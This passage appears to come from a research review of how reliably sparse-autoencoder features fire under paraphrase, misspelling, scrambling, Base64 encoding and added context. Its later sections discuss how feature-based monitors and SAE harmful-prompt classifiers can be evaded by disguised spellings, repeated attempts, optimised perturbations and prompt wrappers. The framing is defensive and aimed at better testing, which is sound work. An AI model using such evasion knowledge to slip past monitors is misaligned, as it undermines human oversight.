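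Quadrupling the budget lowered average sensitivity by almost 15 percentage points, while quadrupling the width hardly changed it. The larger budget also made reconstruction more accurate, so someone choosing SAEs by reconstruction error would have picked those with the least reliable features.

It may seem odd that features drop out more often when there is room for more of them. The explanation in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* concerns how close together the scores are near the cutoff. Here is an example with invented numbers and a budget of three:

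| Feature | Score on original | Score on paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| News report | 7.40 | 7.10 |
| Damaged buildings | 4.00 | 4.30 |
| Earthquake | 2.10 | 2.05 |
| Large numbers | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| Place names | 0.90 | 1.10 |

In the original, the features for news reports, damaged buildings and earthquakes have the three highest scores. In the paraphrase, the earthquake feature's score falls by only 0.05, but the feature for large numbers overtakes it and takes the last of the three places. The earthquake feature's activation therefore drops from 2.10 to zero. The news report feature's score falls six times as much, but the feature stays active because its score was far above the others.

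The paper calls a feature's distance above the cutoff its active margin. In the example, the feature scores 2.10 and the highest unselected score is 2.00, so its margin is 0.10. A feature drops out when the paraphrase reduces its margin by more than the original amount. Here the reduction is 0.20, so the feature drops out.

A few features usually score very high on a text, and many more have low scores that are close together. Raising the budget moves the cutoff down into these low scores. With k = 32, the gap between the last feature selected and the first one rejected was below 0.01 for about 10% of texts. With k = 128, it was that small for 54%.

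The margin predicted well which features would drop out of the top 128 on the paraphrase. The researchers divided the cases into eight equal groups by margin. In the group closest to the cutoff, 94.1% of features dropped out, compared with 44.7% in the fifth group and 0.6% in the group farthest from the cutoff.

These rates probably exaggerate how often a firing feature goes silent. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs, so they seem to include every selected feature. A selected feature doesn't always fire, because the SAE also sets negative scores to zero, and with a budget of 128 the last scores selected are often negative. Many of the features that dropped out near the cutoff may therefore have already been silent on the original. The paper also reports how well the margin ranks the features that go silent below those that keep firing. The score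 is 0.728, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rates for the eight groups would imply about 0.90, so the margin is probably a weaker predictor of real misses than those rates suggest. In six other layers of GPT-2, the score was between 0.747 and 0.850.

Distance from the cutoff also matters in SAEs that don't cap the number of active features. In a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, features stopped firing on the paraphrase in 62% of the tenth of cases closest to the threshold and 1.5% of the tenth farthest from it. The rate across all cases was about 24%. A tester can therefore use the original texts alone to estimate which features are at risk of not firing on a paraphrase.

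### Training features to keep their place

If features go silent because competitors overtake them, training could penalise the overtaking. The method that *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* proposes, pairwise rank stabilisation, gives the SAE pairs of texts and paraphrases alongside its usual training data. For each feature that fires on the original, it looks at the feature's score on the paraphrase, a(x′), and compares it with B, a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff there. The added loss is

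λ × average of max(0, γ − (a(x′) − B))

The penalty is zero when the feature exceeds those competitors by at least a margin γ of 0.01, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. The weight λ sets the penalty's importance relative to reconstruction error.

On the pairs that the researchers used to choose the settings, sensitivity for rare features rose from 0.585 to 0.707. On the 1,712 held-out pairs, it rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 percentage points. Reconstruction error (0.880 to 0.888) and the share of features that ever fire barely changed. All sixteen combinations of settings the researchers tried gave some improvement.

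Simpler remedies did worse. Training the SAE to activate the same set of features on both texts gained 7.1 points on the first set of pairs. Forcing a wide gap at the cutoff lowered sensitivity by 15.6 points, quadrupled the reconstruction error and left more than a quarter of the dictionary unused.

Even after the repair, rare features missed about 45% of the paraphrases in the larger set. Most of the improvement could have come from features firing more often on everything, rather than from better recognition of the content. In the check with mismatched paraphrases, the repair raised the firing rate from 69% to about 76% on the right paraphrase and from 45% to 51% on the wrong one, so the difference between the two grew by only one point.

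The benefit was smaller in newer models. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the baseline was already 0.929, and fell by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma SAE had far fewer texts with a tiny gap at the cutoff (about 18%), so the repair had less to fix.

### Is width or the active budget to blame?

Tian and colleagues found that features are less sensitive in wider SAEs and more sensitive in SAEs with more active features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* reports that width has almost no effect and that sensitivity falls as the number of active features rises.

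Greater width probably does some harm, and the results conflict less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues' average fell by about 7 points over a sixteenfold increase in width, or less than 2 points per doubling. At that rate, it would fall by 3 or 4 points over the fourfold range in the GPT-2 experiment, which would be hard to detect with three SAEs per setting. The GPT-2 paper's own test on Gemma 2 9B agrees with Tian and colleagues' result: with the budget fixed at 64, quadrupling the width lowered sensitivity from 0.672 to 0.647. Karne's wider SAE also gave lower overlaps for every kind of rewriting.

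The disagreement about the number of active features is harder to resolve. It may come from the difference between SAE types, since features in a JumpReLU SAE don't compete for a fixed number of places. But Tian and colleagues saw sensitivity rise with the number of active features across several types, including TopK, although those results were noisy.

The two measures differ in ways that could matter more. Tian and colleagues count a hit if the feature fires on any of the several tokens in a new text. In an SAE with more active features, each feature has more chances to fire, including by mistake. Their sensitivity score has no matching false-alarm rate, so it can't distinguish better detection from more frequent firing. In the GPT-2 experiment, the SAE gets only one averaged vector per text, and more features may be close to the cutoff in that vector than at any single token.

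The GPT-2 comparison also changes which features count as rare. On average, a feature can be active on at most k/width of all activations, which is 0.26% in an SAE with 12,288 features and k = 32, but 4.2% in one with 3,072 features and k = 128. The fixed band from 0.5% to 5% therefore selects features that fire unusually often in the first SAE, but many that fire at ordinary rates in the second. Some of the apparent effect of the budget could come from comparing different kinds of features.

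The paper gives two values for rare-feature sensitivity at the largest width and budget, 0.585 in its main comparison and 0.454 in an appendix table. If 0.585 is right for this experiment, the two smaller budgets at that width must have averaged about 0.56, so raising the budget did not reduce sensitivity in the widest SAE. If 0.454 is right, they averaged about 0.63, and raising the budget reduced sensitivity considerably. Publishing all nine results, rather than the averages, would help resolve this.

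*Beyond Top Words* (2026), which uses SAE features to find topics in collections of documents, suggests that a large budget makes features harder to describe. On every dataset, a larger budget lowered the share of features whose labels could predict their activity on new documents, although the total number of such features generally rose. But a feature can have an accurate label and still be insensitive, so this doesn't settle whether a larger budget reduces sensitivity. A direct test would measure the same features token by token, on both paraphrases and unrelated texts, in SAEs that vary in width and budget separately. For now, the evidence that width reduces sensitivity is stronger than the evidence about the budget.

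### Features that should follow the wording

Some features should stop firing when a text is paraphrased. In one example from *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, the paraphrase changes "favorite color" to "most cherished color", so a feature for the word "favorite" should no longer fire. The paper acknowledges that some features may track words or grammar by design, but its sensitivity score still counts these cases as failures.

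How much this affects the score depends on how many features are tied to wording, and estimates vary widely with the definition. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond to a single word and its variants. Their main test requires one complete word to account for at least 60% of a feature's top 20 activations, and the strongest activation to stand well above the next. In GPT-2 small, 364 features passed this test and 7,171 passed a looser version. Cho and colleagues report these counts as 1.48% and 29%, but they divide the total across all twelve layers by the number of features in one layer. The counts are about 0.1% and 2.4% of all 295,000 features. Most of the 364 were in the first layer, so there can be very few in layer 8, the layer used in the paraphrase study.

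*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that 76% of the features in a different SAE for that layer fired on some token presented by itself. This figure is much higher, but the condition is far weaker. A good earthquake feature would fire on the word "earthquake" alone, and could still fire on "tremor" or on a description that uses neither word. The 76% therefore includes many features that may represent concepts.

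*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most relevant estimate of how many features have a meaning that goes beyond the surface text. Wang, Yang and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from a standard SAE for Qwen3.5 9B. A feature passed if at least six of its ten strong examples shared a stable concept or function that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain. Only 17.2% passed. The rest aren't all tied to wording, because features with no clear pattern also failed, but a randomly chosen feature clearly can't be relied on to fire on a paraphrase.

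The objection is weaker when someone has already labelled the feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They required a real reasoning feature to stay active when a paraphrase changes the style but keeps the logic. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features became active when the researchers inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate them into text without any reasoning. For the remaining candidates they examined, a language model found paraphrases of reasoning that left the feature inactive. Because the model was searching for failures, these paraphrases don't show how often the feature misses reasoning. They do show that "reasoning" was the wrong label, even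 if "words like 'wait'" would have been accurate.

Wang and colleagues measured the same weakness for backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. They chose a backtracking feature in each SAE, then removed cue words such as "wait" from new passages while keeping the change of plan. The features from two token-level SAEs detected backtracking in fewer than 5% of the passages. A feature from an SAE trained on averages over longer stretches of text detected it in 66%. Averaging therefore need not hide content if the SAE was trained on averages, which the GPT-2 SAEs in the paraphrase study were not. In the SAE trained on averages, 34.8% of sampled features passed the test for meaning beyond the surface, twice the share in the standard SAE.

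A tester can address much of the objection by deciding what the feature should represent before running the paraphrases. Features labelled as representing a word or a grammatical form can go into a separate group, where not firing after rewording counts as a success. Labels are unreliable, so it helps to check behaviour as well, for example by requiring that a feature fire in both English and Russian, as Karne does. Retraining the SAE from a different random start could also help. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that did not reappear often had descriptions about letter patterns, capitals or punctuation, while those that did were more often about how words work in context.

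A tester can separate the two explanations by writing two paraphrases for each feature. One keeps the feature's strongest trigger word and changes the rest of the sentence, and the other replaces only that word. If the feature stops firing only when the word is replaced, it probably follows the word. If it also stops firing when the word stays, the cause is more likely a thin margin or a dependence on the surrounding text. Small edits are a fairly gentle test. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) applied six kinds of change to 1,000 English prompts. In all 27 SAEs it examined, minor changes to words and punctuation shifted the features less than added context or new formatting did.

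## Misspelled, scrambled and encoded text

A typo can break a word into unfamiliar tokens, and the model has to work out which word it is before a feature for its meaning can fire. Paraphrases usually avoid this problem because they use correctly spelled words that are common in the training data. SAE researchers have hardly studied misspelled text, so most of what we know comes from research on how models reassemble words from tokens.

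### What the model receives

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one extra letter changes the tokens. "Young" is a single token, but the tokenizer splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg". The model receives only the code numbers of these two tokens, and the first normally stands for a different word.

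Scrambling has the same effect. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Word Form Matters* that a scrambled word, such as "relatinioshp" for "relationship", is rarely in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so it usually becomes several tokens. Spacing out the letters, as in "e a r t h q u a k e", splits a word further, into roughly one token per letter, and the spaces that normally separate words now separate its letters.

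Base64 replaces every three characters with four others, so the original letters disappear and the result depends on where the groups of three begin. By itself, "earthquake" becomes "ZWFydGhxdWFrZQ==", but with a space in front it becomes "IGVhcnRocXVha2U=". Within a longer text, the same word can take three quite different forms depending on its position, and a feature based on spelling would have to match each one separately.

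A typo usually splits a word into pieces as well as changing its letters. Tsuji and colleagues separate these effects with a control that splits the correct spelling, as in "y" and "oung". The same control would work for a feature. If the feature fires on the whole word but not on the correctly spelled pieces, splitting alone is enough to stop it from firing. If it fires on those pieces but not on the misspelled "you" and "neg", the wrong letter probably matters, although the two versions also contain different tokens.

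### How a model reassembles a word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B and fed them to the model in pieces. Near the end of the network, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the whole word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

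Where a word is split can matter a great deal even when it is spelled correctly. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts that a word like "technology" will follow, much as it does after the whole word. When the split is "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" or "iet", apparently because it processes the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

To find out how reassembly works, Busigin and Pinter copied parts of the model's activity from words it had reassembled to words it had not. In pairs that share their last piece, like "poor" and "error", copying the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) moved the failed word's vector about halfway towards the other word. In pairs that share their first piece, copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the output of the layer's feed-forward network,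 which processes each token separately, moved the vector about halfway.

Attention therefore seems to carry some information about the earlier piece to the last token, where the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece. In longer words, the middle pieces help relay this information. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and the feed-forward network had the same roles in twelve models from eight families.

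Their words all had the correct letters, and typos make the task harder. Kaplan and colleagues' best single layer matched about 40% of misspelled words to the right vocabulary entry. Counting a match in any layer raises this to 66%, compared with 93% for correctly spelled words that they had split at random. The model may still have partly recognised some of the remaining third, because the test counts only the single closest match.

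### Where a concept feature could fire

When a word is split into several tokens, a feature for its meaning could first fire reliably at the last one, but estimates of the layer differ. In Llama 2 7B, Busigin and Pinter found that the last token had most of the necessary information by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. Kaplan and colleagues found whole words in the same model only from about layer 8, with a peak around layer 15.

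Busigin and Pinter tested whether a layer holds enough information for later layers to identify the word, while Kaplan and colleagues looked for a vector that already resembles the word's entry in the model's vocabulary. A feature needs something between the two, because it can fire as soon as the vector resembles that layer's usual vector for the whole word along the feature's direction. In this model, that could first happen anywhere between about layer 2 and layer 15.

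The depth also varies between models. Busigin and Pinter found that models with learned position vectors, which GPT-2 uses, took 5 to 10 layers to do most of the processing of words split into two tokens. Models with rotary position encoding, which Llama uses, took 1 to 5. They didn't include GPT-2 small because it was too small, but if it behaves like the other models with learned position vectors, an SAE on one of its first few layers is a poor place to look for features that still fire when a word is misspelled.

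Yang and colleagues found similar variety when they gave models text one character at a time. Gemma 2 9B recovered about 96% of the original tokens, most of them in its early layers, and its accuracy on questions fell by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B recovered about a quarter in its early layers and many more towards the end. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the recovered words' directions from the early layers onwards, but changed little when they removed them only from the later layers. A feature that fires on a spelled-out word only near the end of the network may therefore fire too late to affect the answer. The texts had no added spaces, so these results are only a rough guide to how models process "e a r t h q u a k e".

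Testers can also use an early layer to estimate whether the model will reassemble a word. Busigin and Pinter averaged the layer 2 vectors of words that the model reassembled well, subtracted the average for words that it reassembled badly, and scored new words along the resulting direction. A well-reassembled word outscored a badly reassembled one 94% of the time for words on their own and 97% of the time in sentences. They used only the best and worst fifths of the words, and the score would presumably be less accurate for those in the middle. It still needs testing on typos, but if it works there, it could supplement the check of whether the model can define the altered word.

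### How much scrambling a model can undo

Wei and colleagues took words of at least ten letters and shuffled a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the letters between the first and last. They then compared the vector at the scrambled word's last token with the original word's vector at the same layer. This comparison is more relevant to SAEs than a vocabulary search, because an SAE also reads vectors from one layer.

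At the first layer, the model's representations of the scrambled and original words were unrelated, even when the scrambling was light. They usually became more similar with depth. Wei and colleagues describe the lightly scrambled words as almost completely restored by the final layer, while the fully scrambled ones reached a similarity of only about 0.5. They also report a 30% difference between the two, which would put the lightly scrambled words nearer 0.7 or 0.8. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, heavily scrambled words became less similar to the originals again in the later layers, perhaps because the model had come to represent them as something else.

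A similarity of 0.5 may mean almost no recovery. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments on Llama 2 7B, the vector for a badly reassembled word had an average similarity of 0.43 with a different word that shared one of its pieces. The models and layers differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but Wei and colleagues' results would be easier to interpret with a similar baseline for wrong words.

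When Wei and colleagues replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores, the similarity scores changed surprisingly little. At least in this experiment, the models seem to have identified the words mainly from their letters. If that also holds for other words, clues in the surrounding sentence won't do much to help a model recognize "eathrqauke" as "earthquake".

Even a high similarity doesn't guarantee that a particular feature still fires, so a test has to measure the feature's activation directly. Suppose that the vector for "earthquake" has length 1 and that the part along the earthquake feature's direction has length 0.2. If scrambling removes that part and nothing else, the similarity between the two vectors is √(1 − 0.2²), or about 0.98. The word would look almost perfectly restored, but the earthquake feature would have lost its whole signal.

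### More typos, more active features

*At the Edge of Understanding* is the main SAE study of typos. For its central experiment, the researchers trained a small version of GPT-2, with eight layers and 25 million parameters, only on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-4. These stories contain essentially no typos, so misspelled words are new to the model. The model reads one character per token and the typos never change a word's length, so a misspelled story has as many tokens as the original. Any increase in the number of features that fire therefore can't be due to extra tokens.

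The researchers trained an SAE for every layer, using a ReLU and a penalty on activity so that the number of active features could vary freely. They misspelled an increasing share of the words in 50 stories and counted the different features that fired anywhere in each story. They repeated this with 50 random sets of typos for each share of misspelled words. In layer 6, the count rose almost in a straight line. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features fired than on the clean stories.

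The researchers call the extra features spurious, and they are probably right for this small model. The SAE was trained only on clean stories, so it could not have learned features for typos, and the extra features must normally respond to something else.

In larger models, some of the extra activity could be a response to the typo itself. Tsuji and colleagues looked for individual neurons that were more active on misspelled words than on either whole or correctly split ones, and selected the top 0.5%. When they switched these neurons off in Gemma 2 2B, its accuracy at identifying words from their definitions fell from 86% to 73% when the definition had one typo, and even further, from 100% to 84%, when it had none. These neurons evidently also help the model process text without typos. A feature that fires only on misspelled text could likewise have more than one role.

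*At the Edge of Understanding* also tests Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. When 5% of the words in the questions had typos, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and more features became active in a layer 19 SAE with 65,536 features. The feature count is harder to interpret for Llama than for the small model because Llama's tokenizer will usually split a misspelled word into more tokens, which gives features more token positions where they can fire.

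The 15.7-point drop in accuracy on the original benchmark, with typos in 5% of the words, is also suspiciously large. On a version of the benchmark designed to exclude questions the model might have memorised, typos in 75% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy by only 7.4 points, from 53.7% to 46.3%, while the feature count rose by up to 10.2%. The larger drop may have occurred because Llama had memorised the exact wording of the original questions, or because the clean and altered prompts differed in some way besides the typos. In either case, it is a poor estimate of how much a few typos impair understanding.

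### What the count leaves out

A higher count of active features does not show whether the original concept feature still fires. Suppose that 200 features fire on a clean story and 260 on the misspelled version. All 200 original features may still be active, along with 60 new ones, or 60 of the originals may have stopped firing while 120 new ones appeared. The miss rate is zero in the first case and 30% in the second. The Jaccard index would also differ (0.77 and 0.44), but it would not show which features were lost.

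The study's other main measure has the same limitation. Its "energy score" adds the SAE's reconstruction error to the activity of its features, giving extra weight to features that rarely fire. In the small model, the average score rose from 527.9 on clean text to 568.7 with typos in half the words. Clean passages from Shakespeare scored even higher, at 600.4, so the score detects unfamiliar text in general. A monitor could treat a high score as a warning that feature readings may be less reliable, but the score doesn't identify which features have failed.

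Another experiment comes closer to testing whether the changed features matter. The researchers trained small adjustments to Llama that moved its features on faulty speech transcripts towards their average on clean text. The share of questions about the transcripts that Llama answered exactly rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But it also rose from 60.0% to 67.9% on clean text, which had no errors to repair, so most of the gain may have come from the extra training.

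*At the Edge of Understanding* draws no conclusions about individual features, because retraining an SAE from a different random start gives a different set. A limited search found no other study that follows a named feature from correctly spelled words to misspelled ones. The search did not cover scrambled words, Base64 or leetspeak (which replaces letters with similar-looking digits), so relevant studies may exist. The closest evidence in the case studies is Ronge and colleagues' coffee feature, which fired on part of "cappuchino", but one word is far too little to estimate how often the feature misses misspellings.

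This gap should be fairly easy to fill. Someone could add a typo to the relevant word in each of Karne's English sentences and count how many of the features Karne tested stop firing.

### Accidental typos and deliberate disguise

Random typos are a reasonable model of careless typing, but people also misspell words on purpose. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, describe both kinds. Some people stretch out "wow" for emphasis, while others disguise words to evade spam filters and content moderation. These disguises often use look-alike characters, as in "cl0sed", because they have to get past the software and still be readable to a person.

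A feature's average miss rate on random typos is a poor guide to how easily someone could evade it through repeated attempts. If a feature misses 10% of the altered versions of a word, each independently of the others, a person who tries 20 versions has an 88% chance of finding at least one that it misses (1 − 0.9²⁰). When a feature is used as a monitor, the worst case over a fixed list of readable disguises is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

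Correcting the spelling before the text reaches the model would help with many ordinary typos. Sperduti and Moreo caution that this doesn't solve the whole problem, partly because there is often no single correct spelling, as with "labor" and "labour". A corrector can also erase dialect that carries information. Correction is still useful for diagnosing a miss, because if the feature fires again once the spelling is fixed, the altered letters were the cause.

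Someone can also choose changes to the text for their effect on the SAE. Li and colleagues reported at the EACL conference in 2026 that small optimised changes to an input can alter an SAE's concept readings while the model's own activations barely change. These results should be kept separate from results on typos, because they depend on how well someone searched for effective changes as well as on how reliable the feature is.

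### What to expect from each alteration

Some features respond to letters. For the word "Bayesian", *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) lists features that respond to "ay" and "Ba", all more active than a feature for thinkers and writers such as Spinoza and Machiavelli. The misspelling "Baysian" contains both strings, so the letter features might well stay active even if the others did not.

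The table gives the expected results for an earthquake feature in a middle layer, assuming the rest of the sentence provides no clues. The third column is for a feature that depends on the exact tokens of the correct spelling. The last column is for a genuine concept feature when the model fails to work out the word.

| Alteration | Tracks the concept | Tracks the spelling | Model never recovered the word |
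|---|---|---|---|
| Correct letters, split into "earth" and "quake" | fires on the last piece | silent, unless one piece is enough | silent, but this should be rare |
| One typo ("earhtquake") | fires on the last piece or just after | silent, unless a familiar piece such as "quake" survives | silent |
| Light scrambling ("eathrqauke") | fires, perhaps weakly | silent | silent |
| Unreadable scrambling ("uqkreahtae") | silent, unless the model solves the anagram | silent | silent |
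| Look-alike digit ("e4rthquake") | fires on the last piece or just after | silent, unless "quake" survives | silent |
| Spaced-out letters | fires at or after the last letter | silent | silent, though features for single letters may fire |
| Base64 | fires late in the string, if the model decodes it while reading | silent | silent, though a Base64 feature may fire |

The Base64 row is the least certain. A model may be able to decode a string when asked, yet not do so while reading it. The feature might then not fire anywhere in the string, but only when the model starts to write the decoded text, so the tester should record the feature's activations on the answer as well as on the prompt.

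If a feature doesn't fire on a typo, the result fits both of the last two columns. The split word in the first row helps to tell them apart, because models usually recover a correctly spelled word from its pieces. If the feature fires on the split word but not on the typo, it doesn't need the whole word as one token, so it is more likely that the model failed to read the typo. The model's definition of the misspelled word can then support or weaken that explanation.

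Firing on a typo is also limited evidence that a feature represents a concept. Once the model has reassembled "earhtquake", its vector resembles the one for "earthquake", and any feature that responds to that vector may fire, including one that represents only the English word. Such a feature could pass every misspelling test in a middle layer and still not fire on "tremor" or "terremoto". Tolerance of typos therefore comes partly from the model's early layers, and testing whether the feature follows the concept or just the word requires synonyms and translations.

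## The same content in different surroundings

A feature can fire on a word in one sentence but not on the same word in another. The vector at "shovel", for example, depends on the words before it as well as on the word itself.

### Adding adjectives to a noun

Bolik and colleagues put a noun into the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded which features fired on the noun. They then added up to five adjectives in front of it, one at a time, and recorded the noun's features again after each step. They built 200 of these sequences, mostly with adjectives that suit the noun and describe properties like colour, size and condition.

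Their reasoning is that a shovel doesn't become less of a shovel because it is yellow. If each feature stood for one property, the features on "shovel" in "This is a yellow shovel" would be all the original ones, plus some for yellow. They measured how far real SAEs depart from this with what they call the lost-latent rate:

lost-latent rate = (features that fire on the noun alone but not after the adjectives) / (features that fire on the noun alone)

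This is a miss rate for all of the noun's features together. Suppose 40 features fire on "shovel" in the short sentence, and 26 of them still fire on it when "yellow" comes before it. The other 14 do not, so the miss rate is 14/40, or 35%.

In the smallest Gemma 3 model (270M), the rate was typically between 20% and 60%. All eight models in the study, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 3 27B, had a similar pattern. With one adjective, the rate was lowest in the early layers and levelled off at about 50% in the deeper ones. Using five adjectives instead of one raised the rate by roughly 20 percentage points, with smaller increases after the second adjective.

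The 50% loss is less alarming than it sounds because the rate counts every feature on the noun, including those that have nothing to do with shovels. For example, a feature for nouns that come straight after "a" would fire in "This is a shovel" but should stop firing when "yellow" is added before the noun. The step-by-step results fit this explanation. The first adjective usually switched off the most features, while later ones, which only changed which adjective was next to the noun, switched off fewer.

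Comparing nouns would help separate the two kinds of loss. A feature that fires on "This is a shovel" but not on "This is a bucket" probably has something to do with shovels, so if it stopped firing after "yellow", that would be a real failure. Bolik and colleagues don't make this distinction in their rate.

### Why the noun's features stop firing

When a feature stops firing, its pre-activation may be just under its cutoff or well below zero. Bolik and colleagues treat a clearly negative pre-activation as a sign that something has suppressed the feature, and one near zero as a sign that the vector has only a weak component in the feature's direction. They count a pre-activation as near zero if it lies between −θ and θ, where θ is the feature's learned threshold for JumpReLU SAEs and 0.1 for other types.

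They also ran the same SAE on the activations of earlier layers to see whether the lost features had fired there. For those that had, the last column of the table describes the pre-activations on the noun.

| Model | SAE type | Lost features that fired in an earlier layer | Pre-activation when lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (five sizes) | JumpReLU | up to 50–80% in the middle layers | mostly near zero |
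| Llama 3.1 8B | JumpReLU | about 40% in all layers | mostly near zero |
| GPT-2 small | TopK | up to 50–80% in the middle layers | mostly neither |
| Mistral 7B | ReLU | about 80%, in the few layers available | almost all negative |

Many of the lost features had therefore fired earlier in the model's computation, usually on the noun itself in the Gemma models. This suggests that the model had already used the information by then, although an SAE trained on one layer is an imperfect detector for another.

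The differences in the last column may come from the SAEs as much as from the models. With Mistral's ReLU SAEs, a lost feature counts as near zero only if its pre-activation is between −0.1 and 0. This range is far wider for a JumpReLU SAE, whose thresholds can be in the hundreds, so "near zero" there includes features that only just failed to fire.

GPT-2's lost features fit neither description, probably because many of them still had clearly positive pre-activations but were displaced by other features, as happens in a TopK SAE once k features are active. If k is 32 and 32 features are active on "shovel", then four new features for "yellow" must displace four old ones, and the lost-latent rate is at least 4/32, or 12.5%.

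Interference could explain some of the other losses. Feature directions overlap, so adding information about colour can lower the pre-activation of an unrelated feature. To estimate this effect, Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of up to 2,000 feature directions to the noun's activation. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, mixtures with only positive amounts of each direction switched off about as many features as real adjectives did. The losses from real adjectives grow with depth, but those from the random mixtures did not follow that trend.

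Absorption might also explain the lost features, since a specific feature could replace a general one when the description becomes more specific. The Gemma SAEs' training method reduces absorption, yet they lost features in much the same pattern as the other SAEs. The comparison is rough because the models differ too.

An SAE can pass this kind of test under ideal conditions. Bolik and colleagues trained small ReLU SAEs on artificial activations made by adding known directions, then compared the features that fired on a combination of two directions with those that fired on either direction alone. For SAEs that were wide enough, the overlap was usually between 0.8 and 1. The much larger losses on real sentences suggest that a language model does not represent "yellow shovel" by simply adding "yellow" to "shovel".

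### An unrelated sentence in front

Mei and Ma also tested additions that, unlike adjectives, should make no difference. They started with 1,000 short English prompts, such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater", and altered each in six ways. For each kind of change, they used five patterns with three examples of each. They ran the resulting prompts through 27 SAEs in eight models and read the features at the last token of a phrase that every version shared.

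Their redistribution sensitivity score measures changes that recur. It starts from a feature's average change:

h = average over the altered versions of |a(altered prompt) − a(original prompt)|

Here a is the feature's activation. A feature qualifies only if it responds to at least four of the five patterns and at least 80% of those responses go in the same direction, which excludes erratic features. A prompt's score is the average of h over up to 20 qualifying features with the largest changes. Activations are much larger in some models than in others, so Mei and Ma rescaled the scores to average 1 across the six kinds of change in each SAE.

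| Change | Example | Score | Original features that stop firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | adds "The office window was closed before lunch." | 1.47 | 47% |
| Distracting context | adds an instruction to ignore a note about bicycles | 1.34 | 49% |
| Instruction wrapper | adds "Restate and answer this same request:" | 1.20 | 45% |
| Format wrapper | adds "Prompt:" | 1.16 | 48% |
| Punctuation | adds a comma after "tickets" | 0.53 | 19% |
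| Word substitution | replaces "Maya" with "Olivia" | 0.31 | 13% |

On average, the four additions scored higher than the two small edits in every SAE, and for 997 of the 1,000 prompts each addition scored higher than both edits. When text was added in front, the original and new features had an overlap (Jaccard index) of only 0.36 to 0.39. In Karne's study, the features for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an overlap of 0.39. The two studies used different models and SAEs, but it is surprising that adding a remark about an office window could change the features about as much as translating the text.

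These results don't show that context is more disruptive than an edit of the same size. A sentence adds many more tokens than a comma does, and the score generally rose when Mei and Ma added more text or punctuation. Any edit after the shared phrase has no effect on it.

Added text also moves the original words further from the start of the prompt, which could change their activations by itself. Mei and Ma checked this in Pythia-70M, a small research model, by stopping the original words from attending to the added text. This reduced the response to irrelevant context to 5.5% of its original size and the response to distracting context to 9.6%, so nearly all of the change in that model came from information in the added text. Short wrappers had little effect on Pythia even without this block.

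The changes were also fairly predictable. On altered versions that Mei and Ma had not used to select the features, the selected features changed in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random features from the same pool. With context and wrappers, decreases in activation made up between 63% and 77% of the total change in the selected features. A feature that works on bare sentences may therefore be weaker inside a chatbot's usual prompt format, so anyone who plans to use it as a monitor there should test it in that format.

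### Whether the changes affect a safety classifier

Features can change a lot without affecting anything that depends on them. To test whether these changes matter, Mei and Ma trained two classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts, one using SAE features from layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B and the other using SAE features from layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. Each classifier computes a weighted sum of several hundred feature activations and labels the prompt harmful if the sum passes a threshold. Mei and Ma trained the classifiers only on unaltered prompts and then kept them fixed.

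Altering the prompts affected the classifiers fairly little. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.94 and 0.92 on unaltered prompts and at least 0.90 after every kind of change. Between 4.2% and 9.5% of their decisions changed, depending on the model and the alteration. But even on unaltered prompts, they missed 23% and 33% of the harmful ones at the chosen thresholds.

The size of the redistribution poorly predicted the damage. Extra punctuation changed 7.1% of the decisions in Llama, slightly more than the 6.9% for format wrappers, although its redistribution score was only about half as high. In both models, the score barely correlated with how far a prompt moved towards the wrong side of the threshold (0.12 in Gemma and −0.03 in Llama). A large change in a feature with little weight does little harm, and changes in several features can cancel out. A small change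 can also move a prompt across the threshold if it starts close to it.

A few features nevertheless accounted for much of the classifier's error on altered prompts. When Mei and Ma gave the classifier the original activations of the roughly 20 selected features, 72% of these errors disappeared. Restoring features selected for a different kind of change corrected about 60%, so the same features seem to be vulnerable to several kinds of addition. Restoring activations is useful for diagnosis, but it isn't a practical defence because it requires the unaltered prompt. It also changes only the classifier's input and has no effect on the language model.

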